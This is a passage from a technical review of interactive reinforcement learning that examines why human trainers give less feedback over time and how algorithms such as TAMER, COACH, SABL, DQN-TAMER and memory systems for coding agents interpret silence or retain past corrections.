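Participants could also attach a message to an object, such as the bowl. Many used this to point out what Sophie should pick up next, but the program treated these messages like any others. Many people tried object messages early on and later stopped, and many told the researchers that the messages "did not seem to be working". Fatigue or boredom would not easily explain why many people gave up these messages while feedback became more frequent overall. Still, the researchers didn't randomly vary whether object messages worked, and some participants said they had never understood what these messages meant to Sophie.

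About 70% of all messages were positive, and most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped criticizing Sophie because it did not react immediately, which made them think it was ignoring them. They also suggest that people may have wanted to encourage it.

People don't always stop giving feedback when it fails. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants kept giving treats that reward-maximizing learners exploited. But the researchers had promised participants a bonus for training the learner well, which users of ordinary software don't get.

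### Fatigue and departure

A tired trainer gives less feedback whatever the agent does, and should give more again after a rest. MacGlashan and colleagues name fatigue as the main alternative to relative judgement in explaining why feedback fell in earlier studies. There is little direct evidence of fatigue in people who volunteer feedback. The museum visitors' feedback fell within 15 minutes, which fits fatigue but also fits most of the other causes. Sophie's trainers gave more feedback as they went on, so longer training doesn't always reduce feedback. However, they could stop whenever they liked and may have stopped before they got tired. Answering an agent's questions can also tire people.

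People who stop using an agent also stop giving it feedback. They may leave because the job is done or because the agent was useless, so an agent that treats their silence as approval will badly misjudge the people who found it useless. Ho and colleagues suggest that a teacher may also lose motivation after a long stretch with little progress, but they leave the burdens of teaching to future work.

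### Telling the causes apart

The causes should differ in how they affect praise, criticism of rare mistakes, and what people do if a good agent suddenly gets worse. The table shows the expected effects of each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Praise for good work | Criticism of a rare mistake | If the agent suddenly gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Fades once the agent is good enough | Fades too | Criticism returns when the person is no longer content |
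| Relative judgement | Fades as good work becomes normal | Gets harsher | Immediate criticism, then praise for any recovery |
| Effort | Stops early | Stops when the person expects few repeats | Returns if the likely saving exceeds the cost |
| Boredom or changed tastes | Fades, or turns into criticism of the same behaviour | Fades as interest goes | Weak response, unless the change revives interest |
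| Belief that feedback has no effect | Stops | Stops, as does criticism of common mistakes | Little response |
| Fatigue | Falls during a session | Falls during a session | Weak late in a session, stronger after a rest |
| Departure | Stops | Stops | No response |

An experimenter could use these differences by scripting an agent that behaves well for a long time and then gets worse, while letting people stay silent. Knox and colleagues found that a learner's mistakes can bring more feedback, which suggests that at least some of their quiet trainers were still watching and thought it worth responding. Ho and colleagues scripted a relapse on day 13 of their longer experiment, but they analyzed feedback only from days 2 to 12. Their participants also had to respond to every step, so even the full data could not show whether silent trainers would have started giving feedback again.

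To separate fatigue from the other causes, the experimenter could randomly vary whether the relapse comes early, late or after a day's break. Testing for relative judgement requires showing people the same action after different histories, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, but also letting them stay silent. To test whether people stop because they feel ignored, the experimenter could give two groups equally good agents and have only one agent react visibly to comments. Thomaz and colleagues planned something similar, a version of Sophie that undoes its last action after criticism. Varying the number of clicks a comment takes would test the effect of effort.

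In a field experiment described in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009) told MovieLens users how many films the median user had rated. Those below the median then rated over six times as many films a month as before, while those above it cut their monthly ratings by 62%. The heavy raters may have decided they had already done their share, which is another reason to give less feedback that has little to do with how well the system works.

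Most existing data can't separate the causes, because several of them change together over time. While Cobot was learning to give User M more roll calls, the roll calls may have lost their novelty, and User M may have tired of typing commands or visited less often. Any of these changes would have lowered User M's curve.

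## How learning algorithms interpret silence

An agent can't observe why a person gave no feedback on a step, but its learning algorithm still has to handle that step. The algorithm can count the step as a reward of zero, skip it, treat the action as no better or worse than usual, or use the person's past feedback habits to estimate whether the action was right. Depending on the choice, the same silence can make the agent abandon a good behavior, keep it unchanged or become more confident in it.

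### Silence as a reward of zero

The simplest way to learn from a trainer is to put her feedback in the place of a programmed reward. Praise counts as 1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. The agent keeps a value Q for each action and, whenever it takes that action, moves Q a tenth of the way towards the reward r:

new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (r − old Q)

Suppose that earlier praise has given a correct action a value of 0.8, and that the trainer once praised a wrong action by mistake, giving it a value of 0.3. The agent keeps taking the correct action, and the trainer, who is satisfied, says nothing. Each silent step reduces the correct action's value by 10%, so it falls to 0.72, then to 0.65, and after ten steps to 0.28. The wrong action now has the higher value, so the agent switches to it.

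If the trainer is still watching and criticizes the wrong action, its value drops to 0.17 and the agent immediately returns to the correct one. If she stays silent, the wrong action also loses a tenth of its value and falls to 0.27, so the correct action has the higher value again. From then on, the agent alternates between the two as both values shrink. It used to choose correctly every time and now does so half the time, although nobody has criticized it.

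Some agents would drift from the correct action even if no other action had been praised. Zhang and colleagues describe a common rule that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and a smaller τ favours higher-valued actions more strongly. With τ at 0.2, an agent choosing between the correct action, valued at 0.8, and an untried one, valued at 0, picks the correct one 98% of the time. That falls to 80% after the correct action has met with silence ten times, and to 54% after thirty.

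When a trainer goes silent, value estimates fall more slowly in agents that look further ahead. One example is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares with methods designed for human trainers. Q-learning replaces r in the update with r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a step that gets no feedback can keep some value if it leads to a good state. But if the trainer is silent everywhere, the values of later states shrink too, and eventually all values approach zero.

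The shrinking does little harm as long as the trainer still criticizes mistakes. The correct action's estimated value then falls towards 0, but the values of the other actions drop below 0 when the agent tries them. Shah and colleagues tested Q-learning with a simulated trainer whose feedback was exactly the advantage, which is 0 for anything the agent always does. On a 10-by-10 grid, the algorithm still appeared to learn the best behaviour, though they could not prove that it always would. The shrinking becomes dangerous when the trainer stops criticizing as well as praising.

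In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built a learner called M+0, which counts silence as zero, to compare with their own algorithms. M+0 gives every past step equal weight, so a praised action loses value more slowly than in the example above. Eight praises in ten steps average 0.8, and ten more silent steps lower that to 0.4 instead of 0.28.

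Loftin and colleagues modelled M+0's treatment of silence on Cobot, but Cobot used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, instead of keeping simple averages. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report this in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* but leave the details to another paper, so their account doesn't show whether silence weakened what Cobot had learned. Any such effect on User M's policy was small, because Cobot ended up choosing roll calls for this user with probability 0.99 even though the feedback had become less frequent.

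A designer who knows that a trainer mainly criticizes could give silence a positive value. Loftin and colleagues point out that this can backfire too. If silence counts as 0.5, the estimated value of an action rated 0.8 falls towards 0.5 as a satisfied trainer stays silent, and the agent may eventually choose something else. This happens because the agent averages in 0.5 at every silent step, even if the silence is further evidence that the action is right.

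### Silence as missing data

TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback, avoids this decay by updating only when it receives feedback. If it predicts 0.8 for the correct action and the trainer then leaves for a month, it still predicts 0.8 when she returns. An agent that got nine situations out of ten right when the feedback stopped will keep getting those nine right and keep making the same mistake in the tenth.

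Skipping silent steps also discards information about how often people comment. Suppose a trainer praises one action every time and another only once in twenty times. After enough practice, TAMER predicts the same feedback of 1 for both, because it ignores the nineteen silences. Whether it should count them depends on why the trainer was silent. She may have been looking elsewhere, or she may have thought the second action was usually a mistake and preferred not to say so.

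TAMER copes better with a trainer who stops praising than with one who praises less warmly. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added into one large reward. Then they taught it to move towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

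Some invented numbers show why. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and moves its prediction halfway towards each new reward. A single reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the 3 for moving forward, so the robot moves. If the trainer had pressed nothing, the prediction would have remained at 4 and the robot would have stayed where it was. MacGlashan and colleagues designed this case to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the problem would come up in normal training. But a trainer whose praise fades as the agent improves would give this kind of small reward.

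### Silence as no advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who judge an action against what the agent usually does. Once the agent takes a good action every time, that action is no better than its usual behavior, so its advantage is zero and it makes sense for such a trainer to say nothing.

COACH doesn't predict feedback. It keeps a policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, which depends on a list of adjustable numbers called θ. After feedback f, it makes the update

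new θ = old θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to change θ so that the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken rises fastest. Praise moves θ in that direction and makes the action more likely, criticism moves θ the opposite way, and silence leaves θ where it was. Taking the logarithm has the effect of dividing by the action's probability. Without this, an action that the agent takes nine times in ten would get nine times as much adjustment as one it takes once in ten, simply because it comes up more often.

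The method works because of a standard result about policies. Multiplying the gradient above for each action by the action's value Q(s,a), then averaging over the states and actions the agent meets, gives the direction in which changing θ most increases the agent's expected total reward. If the trainer's feedback always equaled Q(s,a), COACH's average update would therefore point in that direction.

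The trainer can also subtract the state value V(s) from her feedback without changing this average. V(s) is the same for every action, and the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting it cancel out on average. The resulting feedback, Q(s,a) − V(s), is called the advantage. With suitable step sizes, COACH then converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve it, though a very different policy could still be better.

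Suppose an agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, and picks the good one with probability p. Its average result is p, so the good action has an advantage of 1 − p and the bad one has −p.

If a single number θ controls the choice in the usual way, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient happens to be 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one. At p = 0.9, the average update, before multiplying by the step size, is

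0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

This is also the rate at which the agent's average result rises with θ, as it should be. But 0.081 of the 0.09 comes from criticism of the one action in ten that is wrong. If a trainer gives the right amount of praise but says nothing about mistakes, only 0.009 remains, and the agent would still learn in the right direction but ten times more slowly.

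Isbell and colleagues believed that Cobot's satisfied users let mistakes pass in this way. But their curves add up all of each user's feedback, so we can't tell whether users punished unwanted actions less often or less harshly, or whether Cobot took fewer of them.

We can also test whether these users judged by advantage by looking at how much feedback they gave in total. In the two-action example, a trainer gives praise of 1 − p with probability p and criticism of p with probability 1 − p. The average size of the feedback is therefore 2p(1 − p) per step, which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. We can apply this roughly to Cobot, which had nine actions, by counting a user's favourites as worth 1 and the rest as 0. For User M, who liked both of Cobot's two kinds of roll call, p rose from 0.22 to 0.99, so the feedback should eventually have dropped from 0.35 to 0.02 per step, and it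 did decline. For User S, who liked comments on the mood of the room, p rose only from 0.11 to 0.38, so the feedback should have more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.47, but it also declined.

The calculation is crude because Cobot mixed the policies of everyone in the room, so it never quite followed either user's. Still, Cobot was far from doing what User S wanted most of the time. If relative judgement were the only cause, User S would have had plenty left to comment on, so something else, such as effort or boredom, probably contributed.

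COACH and TAMER both do nothing when a trainer gives no feedback at all, but they respond differently to faint praise. Any praise, however small, makes COACH take the action more often, so the reward that sent TAMER's robot forward would have made a COACH robot more likely to stay. A trainer using COACH can therefore let her praise fade without undoing her work.

The effect of silence on COACH depends on which comments are missing. If the trainer overlooks half of all steps at random, the average update is half as large but points in the same direction, so the agent takes about twice as many steps to learn. If she tends to miss a particular kind of step, such as mistakes that show up only later, the update can point in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the best action, which the trainer no longer comments on, and occasionally tries a slightly worse one, which she praises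 because it is different. COACH would gradually shift the agent towards the worse action.

Real feedback never exactly equals the advantage. To calculate the advantage, a trainer would need to know the agent's probabilities, which she can only guess by watching the agent. The argument holds as long as she is right on average, so random errors do no lasting harm.

To make better use of sparse feedback, the version of COACH for real robots applies each comment to many earlier actions. The program keeps a running total of past gradients and multiplies it by a number λ slightly below 1 at every step. When the trainer comments, the update uses this total instead of the latest gradient. On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for ordinary praise and criticism. An action from 20 steps (about two-thirds of a second) earlier got 36% as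 much credit as the latest one. For a stronger reward they used 0.9999, so an action from 33 seconds earlier got about 90% as much. One reward at the end of a long manoeuvre could therefore reinforce all of it, including the parts the trainer had watched in silence.

With this version, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, partly because it kept forgetting one lesson while learning the next. The comparison was informal, with a single trainer who knew how COACH worked and deliberately let the praise fade, as COACH allows.

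Shah and colleagues later accepted the argument for advantage feedback but showed that COACH can settle on a worse policy if the trainer instead gives an ordinary reward for each step, because COACH ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. If a reward is worth half as much one step later, going right is better, with 10 against 4 + 5 = 9. COACH adds up the rewards for going left as 14 and goes left. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t.

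The learning algorithm E-COACH provably also works for a trainer who gives 1 for every action she agrees with and 0 for every other. Such a trainer never criticizes, and her silence always means that the action was wrong. E-COACH learns from her because only right actions keep earning a reward, and it makes no special use of the silence. But the proof assumes that she stays consistent, and a person who stops rewarding actions the agent has mastered breaks this assumption.

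### Silence as evidence

The meaning of a silence depends on when the trainer tends to be silent. Suppose an agent considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, and the trainer doesn't respond to it. If she is silent after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, the chance that the action was right rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the rates are reversed because she comments mainly to praise, it falls to 18%. If she has left, she is silent whatever the agent does, and the chance stays at 50%.

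Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this reasoning into an algorithm called SABL, for "Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning". They describe a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise criticizes it. Allowing for her errors, the chances of silence are

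P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each possible action is the one the trainer wants. After every step, it multiplies each probability by the chance of the trainer's response if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then takes the action with the highest probability. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or a wrong action, so a silent step changes nothing. Skipping silent steps, as TAMER does, is therefore reasonable with a trainer who is as likely to stay silent after a right action as after a wrong one, but it wastes information with any other trainer.

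An agent seldom knows these numbers in advance, so a second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them from the trainer's past responses. Praise and criticism show which actions are right in some situations. The agent can then count how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and use the result to interpret her silence in situations where she has given little feedback. I-SABL starts with a guess at the right actions, finds the trainer habits that would best explain the history if the guess were true, and uses those habits to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing.

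Each candidate action in a situation then has a score:

score = A × (praises − criticisms) + B × silences

A, the weight given to explicit praise, is positive if the trainer is right more often than wrong. B, the weight given to silence, is positive if she is silent more often after right actions than after wrong ones, and negative if the reverse is true. For a trainer with known habits, A is ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the probability that she misjudges an action, and B is ln(P(silence | right)/P(silence | wrong)). If ε is 0.05 and she stays silent after 90% of the actions she judges right (μ+ = 0.9) and 10% of those she judges wrong (μ− = 0.1), A is about 2.9 and B about 1.8, so a silent step counts for roughly 60% as much as explicit praise. If μ+ and μ− were swapped, silence would count against the action by the same amount.

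### How well the inference works

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms in an online game in which volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The agent had no information that neighbouring points required the same direction, so it had to learn a separate response for each of the 12 points.

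In the first experiment, 71 people finished training at least one dog. Agents using SABL learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 19% for M+0, which counts silence as zero, and 17% for M−0, a similar learner that skips silence. SABL also skipped silent steps in this experiment, because the researchers had set μ+ and μ− equal, so its lead must have come from how it used explicit feedback. For example, SABL counted only the last key press for each action, so a trainer could correct a slip, while the other two added all the presses together.

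The second experiment is the better test because it compares SABL with I-SABL, and the two differ mainly in how they treat silence. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. They reached 50% and 75% correct about equally fast, and I-SABL was faster only after that. We would expect this if I-SABL first needs explicit feedback to learn the trainer's habits. But only 26 people finished training a virtual dog, and most participants had trained real dogs.

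Many dog trainers reward right actions with treats and avoid punishing wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 dog-training sessions from two experiments by whether people responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. People responded to most right actions but not most wrong ones in 125 sessions, and to most of both in 93. They responded mainly to wrong actions in only 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. In the 125 sessions, silence more often than not followed a mistake, so an agent that took silence for approval would usually have learned the wrong lesson.

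Paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk behaved differently with the same dog and rats. They responded frequently to both right and wrong actions in 85% of sessions, and gave mainly praise in only 14%. I-SABL helps less with people who respond this often, since they leave few silences to interpret.

Simulations of trainers show what happens when an agent makes the wrong assumption. The agent moved on a 15-by-15 grid with 192 possible tasks, which differed in their goals and the obstacles to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps the agent took to identify the right task.

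| Trainer's habit | I-SABL, which infers the habit | SABL, skipping silence | SABL, taking silence to mean "wrong" | SABL, taking silence to mean "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually praises and criticizes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mainly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Mainly criticizes | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence made learning slow but safe. When the trainer favoured praise or criticism, assuming the right habit made learning two to four times as fast, and assuming the opposite habit usually made it fail. I-SABL came close to the best result in two rows and was somewhat slower in the third, where the trainer mainly criticized. It needed about 15 explicit comments from that trainer, compared with 37 for the version that ignored silence. As the agent improved, she had less to criticize, and I-SABL treated her growing silence as approval.

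The test conditions favoured the algorithms, because the simulated trainers followed the same three-number model that the algorithms assume. A trainer who mainly praised was silent after 90% of the actions she thought wrong and 10% of those she thought right, and these rates never changed.

### Trainers who change their habits

People who comment less over time don't reward and punish at fixed rates. One of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers began by rewarding everything the dog did right and ignoring everything it did wrong. As the dog improved, this person still ignored wrong actions but rewarded right ones only occasionally, so silence, which had meant "wrong" at first, came to mean very little. Another volunteer allowed mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished them once it had learned.

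Suppose SABL is configured for a trainer who mainly praises, with μ+ at 0.1, μ− at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, and this is correct at first. She praises an action five times, giving it a score of 5 × 2.94 = 14.7, then stops because she is satisfied. Each silence now lowers the score by 1.8, so after nine silences it is below zero. Since an untried action has a score of exactly zero, the agent drops the praised action and tries something new. Counting silence as zero reward can't cause this switch by itself, because it lowers a praised action's score towards that of an untried action but never below it.

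I-SABL revises its estimate of the trainer's habits during training, but it assumes that one set of habits explains the whole history. A trainer might be silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones in the first half of training, then after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones in the second half. If right and wrong actions are equally common throughout, she is silent after 55% of each overall. I-SABL would then treat silence as uninformative, even though it was evidence of a wrong action in the first half and of a right action in the second.

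Loftin and colleagues checked for such changes by comparing the first and second halves of each session. In their first experiment, trainers stayed in the same category in about 85% of sessions. The most common change, in about 7%, was from mainly praising to both praising and criticizing. This is only weak evidence that trainers' habits are stable, because the sessions lasted minutes and the categories are broad. A trainer who went from responding to 95% of correct actions to responding to 55% would have stayed in the same category.

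The researchers suggest extending the model to allow for changes in a person's habits. An algorithm could, for instance, give more weight to recent responses. But it learns her current habits by comparing her silences with her explicit feedback. When she comments less, it has fewer comments to use in that comparison, so its estimate is least reliable when she is silent after most steps.

### Trainers who have left

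The most extreme change in a trainer's habits is leaving altogether. Suppose the trainer who is silent after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones has left, and the agent keeps repeating one action in the same situation. Its estimate of the chance that the action is right rises from 50% to 82% after the first silence, 95% after the second and 99% after the third, even though these silences are not evidence about the action. With a trainer who mainly praises, the same three silences would lower the estimate to 1%, and the agent would abandon an action that may have been good.

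Silence misleads an agent less if its model includes the possibility that the trainer has left. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the trainer has already gone for good. After three silences, its estimate that the action is right reaches 88% instead of 99%, which is about its peak. A trainer who was present would praise a right action one time in ten, so a long run of silence makes it increasingly likely that nobody is there. After thirty silences, the estimate is back down to 58%. SABL and I-SABL don't include this possibility, since they assume that the trainer's habits stay the same throughout.

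An agent could learn more from the response to a mistake. If it twice does something it knows is wrong and hears nothing, a 10% suspicion that the trainer has left rises to about 74%, because a trainer who was watching would let both mistakes pass only 4% of the time. But the agent would have to make the mistakes, and the test works only with people who still object to them. Satisfied users who let an occasional mistake pass, as Isbell and colleagues believed Cobot's users did, would seem to have left.

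## Learning from the feedback already given

An agent can keep improving after people stop commenting, even if it never works out what their silence means. It can study the old comments again, learn from another signal such as the score in a game, or turn a comment into a rule for later cases. But old comments may be wrong or out of date, and the people who made them may not be typical.

### Replaying old comments

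Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues' neural-network version of TAMER, learns from each comment many times. The agent stored every comment along with the recent actions it might refer to. It updated its network whenever the trainer commented, and also every 10 steps using a random sample from the store. Trainers commented about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network got about four updates from new comments and ten from stored ones. By the end of a 15-minute session, the store held roughly 1,000 comments.

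Replaying stored comments helps because a large network learns only part of what it can from a comment in one small update. But replay can't supply judgements the trainer never made, so it changes little once the network predicts the stored comments well.

It also treats old comments as if they were still valid. A trainer who judges an agent against its usual behaviour may praise a clumsy detour in the first minute and punish it in the tenth. The network would learn something like the average of the two. If her feedback declines, most of the stored comments will be early ones, so the average will be closer to her earlier, more lenient standard. Warnell and colleagues did not test this effect, but it follows from how replay works.

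### Learning from the task as well

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, designed an agent for trainers who leave before it has finished learning. It has two models. H(s,a) predicts the trainer's feedback, as in Deep TAMER. Q(s,a) predicts the total reward from the task itself, using a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural-network version of Q-learning. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

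α_q × Q(s,a) + α_h × H(s,a)

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the agent multiplies α_h, the weight on human feedback, by 0.9999, so this weight halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 5% in 30,000. Eventually, the agent follows only the task reward.

In an invented example, H is 0.8 for going left and 0 for going right, while Q is 0.2 for left and 0.5 for right. At first, left scores 1.0 and right scores 0.5, so the agent goes left. If the predictions don't change, it switches to going right after about 9,800 steps, when α_h falls below 0.375. The switch corrects the trainer's mistake if left was the wrong choice. If left was correct, the agent has had thousands of steps to learn this from the task reward, and Q for left should have risen.

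Arakawa and colleagues also tried adding the feedback to the task reward. This helped when feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed by up to two steps, the agent did about as well as one that got no feedback.

In the tests, the agents played two simple games, with programs acting as trainers. In Maze, the agent had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. In Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and drop them at their destination. The simulated trainer gave +1 for a step that brought the agent closer to its current target and −1 for any other step. After 30 episodes, or attempts at the task, the trainer permanently stopped giving feedback.

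The researchers ran each test 30 times. Deep TAMER stagnated once the feedback stopped, because it chose its actions only by predicted feedback. DQN-TAMER kept improving and outperformed the other methods in both games, though the researchers show this only in charts. Their version of Deep TAMER also replayed stored comments, which suggests that replay alone isn't enough to keep an agent improving after feedback stops.

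DQN-TAMER keeps using predictions of the trainer's feedback after she leaves. If each episode took 100 steps, α_h, the weight on those predictions, would still be 0.74 after 30 episodes, and they would continue to guide the agent for thousands of steps.

The simulated trainers were much simpler than people. They stopped giving feedback abruptly at a fixed time, whereas a person may gradually give less because the agent is doing well. They also ignored walls when measuring distance, so they would punish a necessary detour. A person might make that mistake too, but would probably notice the wall eventually.

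A more serious limitation is that DQN-TAMER needs a task reward. Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to vacuum before it mops, but its programmed reward only measures how clean the floor is. As α_h shrinks, the robot will gradually stop following her preference, even though she hasn't changed her mind. The method works only when a programmer has already written down the goal and feedback helps the agent learn to reach it faster.

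### Keeping advice as rules

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that many agents that learn from a trainer's advice use it once and then discard it, so the trainer has to repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. Bignold and colleagues instead had an agent store each recommended action and reuse it. They tested this on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 400 states.

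Their simulated trainer was available on about 47% of steps and gave correct advice about 95% of the time, figures taken from an earlier trial with people. An agent that discarded advice received 134,590 recommendations on average, while one that stored advice received 255. The difference is partly a result of the design, because the trainer never advised the second agent twice about the same state, which limited it to 400 recommendations. But the second agent also learned faster, so it didn't need the repeated advice.

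Storing advice also makes mistakes last. An agent that always followed stored advice did well for the first few episodes, then got worse as it accumulated wrong recommendations, until it could no longer build up enough momentum to climb the hill. Since an agent can't easily tell which advice is wrong, Bignold and colleagues had theirs follow all stored advice less often with each episode. It started at 80% of the time and relied increasingly on what it had learned from the task reward. But when the trainer was right only 47% of the time, the agent that stored advice still did worse than the one that discarded it, because it kept repeating the trainer's mistakes.

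A recommendation applies to just one of the 400 states, but a rule can cover them all. In Mountain Car, "push right if the car is moving right, otherwise push left" is enough. With rules, the agent needed 2 pieces of advice instead of 254 and performed about as well. In a simulated driving task, it needed 2 instead of 232.

The trainer can also correct a rule that is too broad. If she disagrees with what the agent is about to do, the agent shows her the situation in which she gave the relevant rule. She names a difference between the two situations, and the agent adds an exception to the rule. She doesn't have to remember all her other rules.

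The simulated trainers had ready-made rules, but a person would have to think of them. Bignold and colleagues expect this to take more time and thought than recommending an action, though they didn't measure it. The drop from 254 recommendations to two rules may therefore overstate how much work a person would save.

### Corrections in a language model's memory

When a user corrects a coding agent, the agent can save the correction as text and include it in the language model's input on later jobs. This is useful because the developer doesn't retrain the model each time a user objects, and in everyday use the agent often has no score to learn from once the user stops giving feedback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) separates saved preferences from saved facts because the agent applies a preference as a standing instruction.

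Saving a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from one person's coding sessions over about two months and built 19 tasks in which the same preferences applied. Without any saved preferences, six language models complied with 31.6% of them on average. Mem0, a system that stores past interactions and retrieves those that seem relevant, raised compliance to 42.5%. Putting all the preferences directly into the model's input raised it to 55%, but even then the models sometimes broke a rule after repeating it in their own plans.

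Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, turns a correction into a rule, including when the rule applies and any exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares a check and has the agent revise work that fails. To test TellOnce, the researchers let simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the agents' memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections, much as if the users had stopped commenting. The table shows the percentage of answers that violated at least one preference on two sets of tasks, ClawArena and MemoryArena. PGMem is another memory system.

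| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

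The checks made a large difference on ClawArena. GPT-5.6 Sol violated preferences in 55.5% of answers when it received the relevant rules only as text, and in 39.2% with the full system. TellOnce didn't consistently improve agents' task performance, but it helped somewhat in a separate test where the feedback was about the quality of the work. After learning from 60 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 instead of 37.0 on its first attempts at new ones.

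These results show that an agent can keep following corrections after users stop giving feedback, at least when the users are simulated and their preferences stay the same. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they barely tested TellOnce with users who repeatedly change their minds.

### Memories that are too general or out of date

A saved correction can do harm if the agent applies it too widely. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) saves an agent's own corrections once an automatic checker confirms that they improve the result. In its example, a database query should find people aged at least 18, but the agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. The correction is "age >= 18". If the agent saved this as a general rule about ages, it would get a later query for people over 18 wrong. The system therefore saves the condition for using it, which is that the boundary value must count.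 *MindMemOS* (2026) keeps corrections that matter only for the current job out of long-term memory.

Preferences can also change after the agent has saved them. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that had to choose the right tools for different tasks, and then reversed which tools worked. During the reversal, an agent that kept all its memories active succeeded 21% of the time, while one with no memory succeeded 31% of the time. An agent that withdrew memories after enough new evidence contradicted them succeeded 95% of the time. The agents were simple programs, so we can't infer from these figures how often language models would make such mistakes. More importantly, the simulation supplied new evidence after every attempt, whereas a user who has stopped commenting may never mention that her preferences have changed.

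An agent can fail to update even if she does mention it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who first preferred familiar places and predictable outings, then described exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. The system stored and retrieved both descriptions but didn't treat the second as replacing the first. When the user asked about a tightly scheduled six-hour tour, the system still relied partly on the old preference.

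It can be better to mark an old preference as withdrawn than to delete it. *HabitusMem* (2026) does this so that the agent can recognise the same idea in different words and avoid it. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent kept a summary of a user's food preferences and crossed out those she had dropped. Its reward over her 20 tasks was 0.18 higher than that of an agent that searched through old records.

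*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 interests through records of what users engaged with and classified 13% as fading. The best system it tested scored 79.9% at tracking changes in preferences, but relied on an outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. The paper recommends giving an old preference less weight when later behaviour stops supporting it. That makes sense for engagement, since someone who no longer watches cycling videos has probably lost interest in cycling, but less sense for corrections. A developer who no longer asks for shorter code comments may already be getting them, and an agent that lets the rule fade would go back to writing long ones.

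### How much the missing comments matter

If people will only give feedback for a while, the beginning may be the best time. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), ten volunteers advised agents playing a small version of Pac-Man. The agents also learned from the game's score over 30,000 episodes. Advice given mainly at the start helped far more than advice spread throughout training or given mainly near the end.

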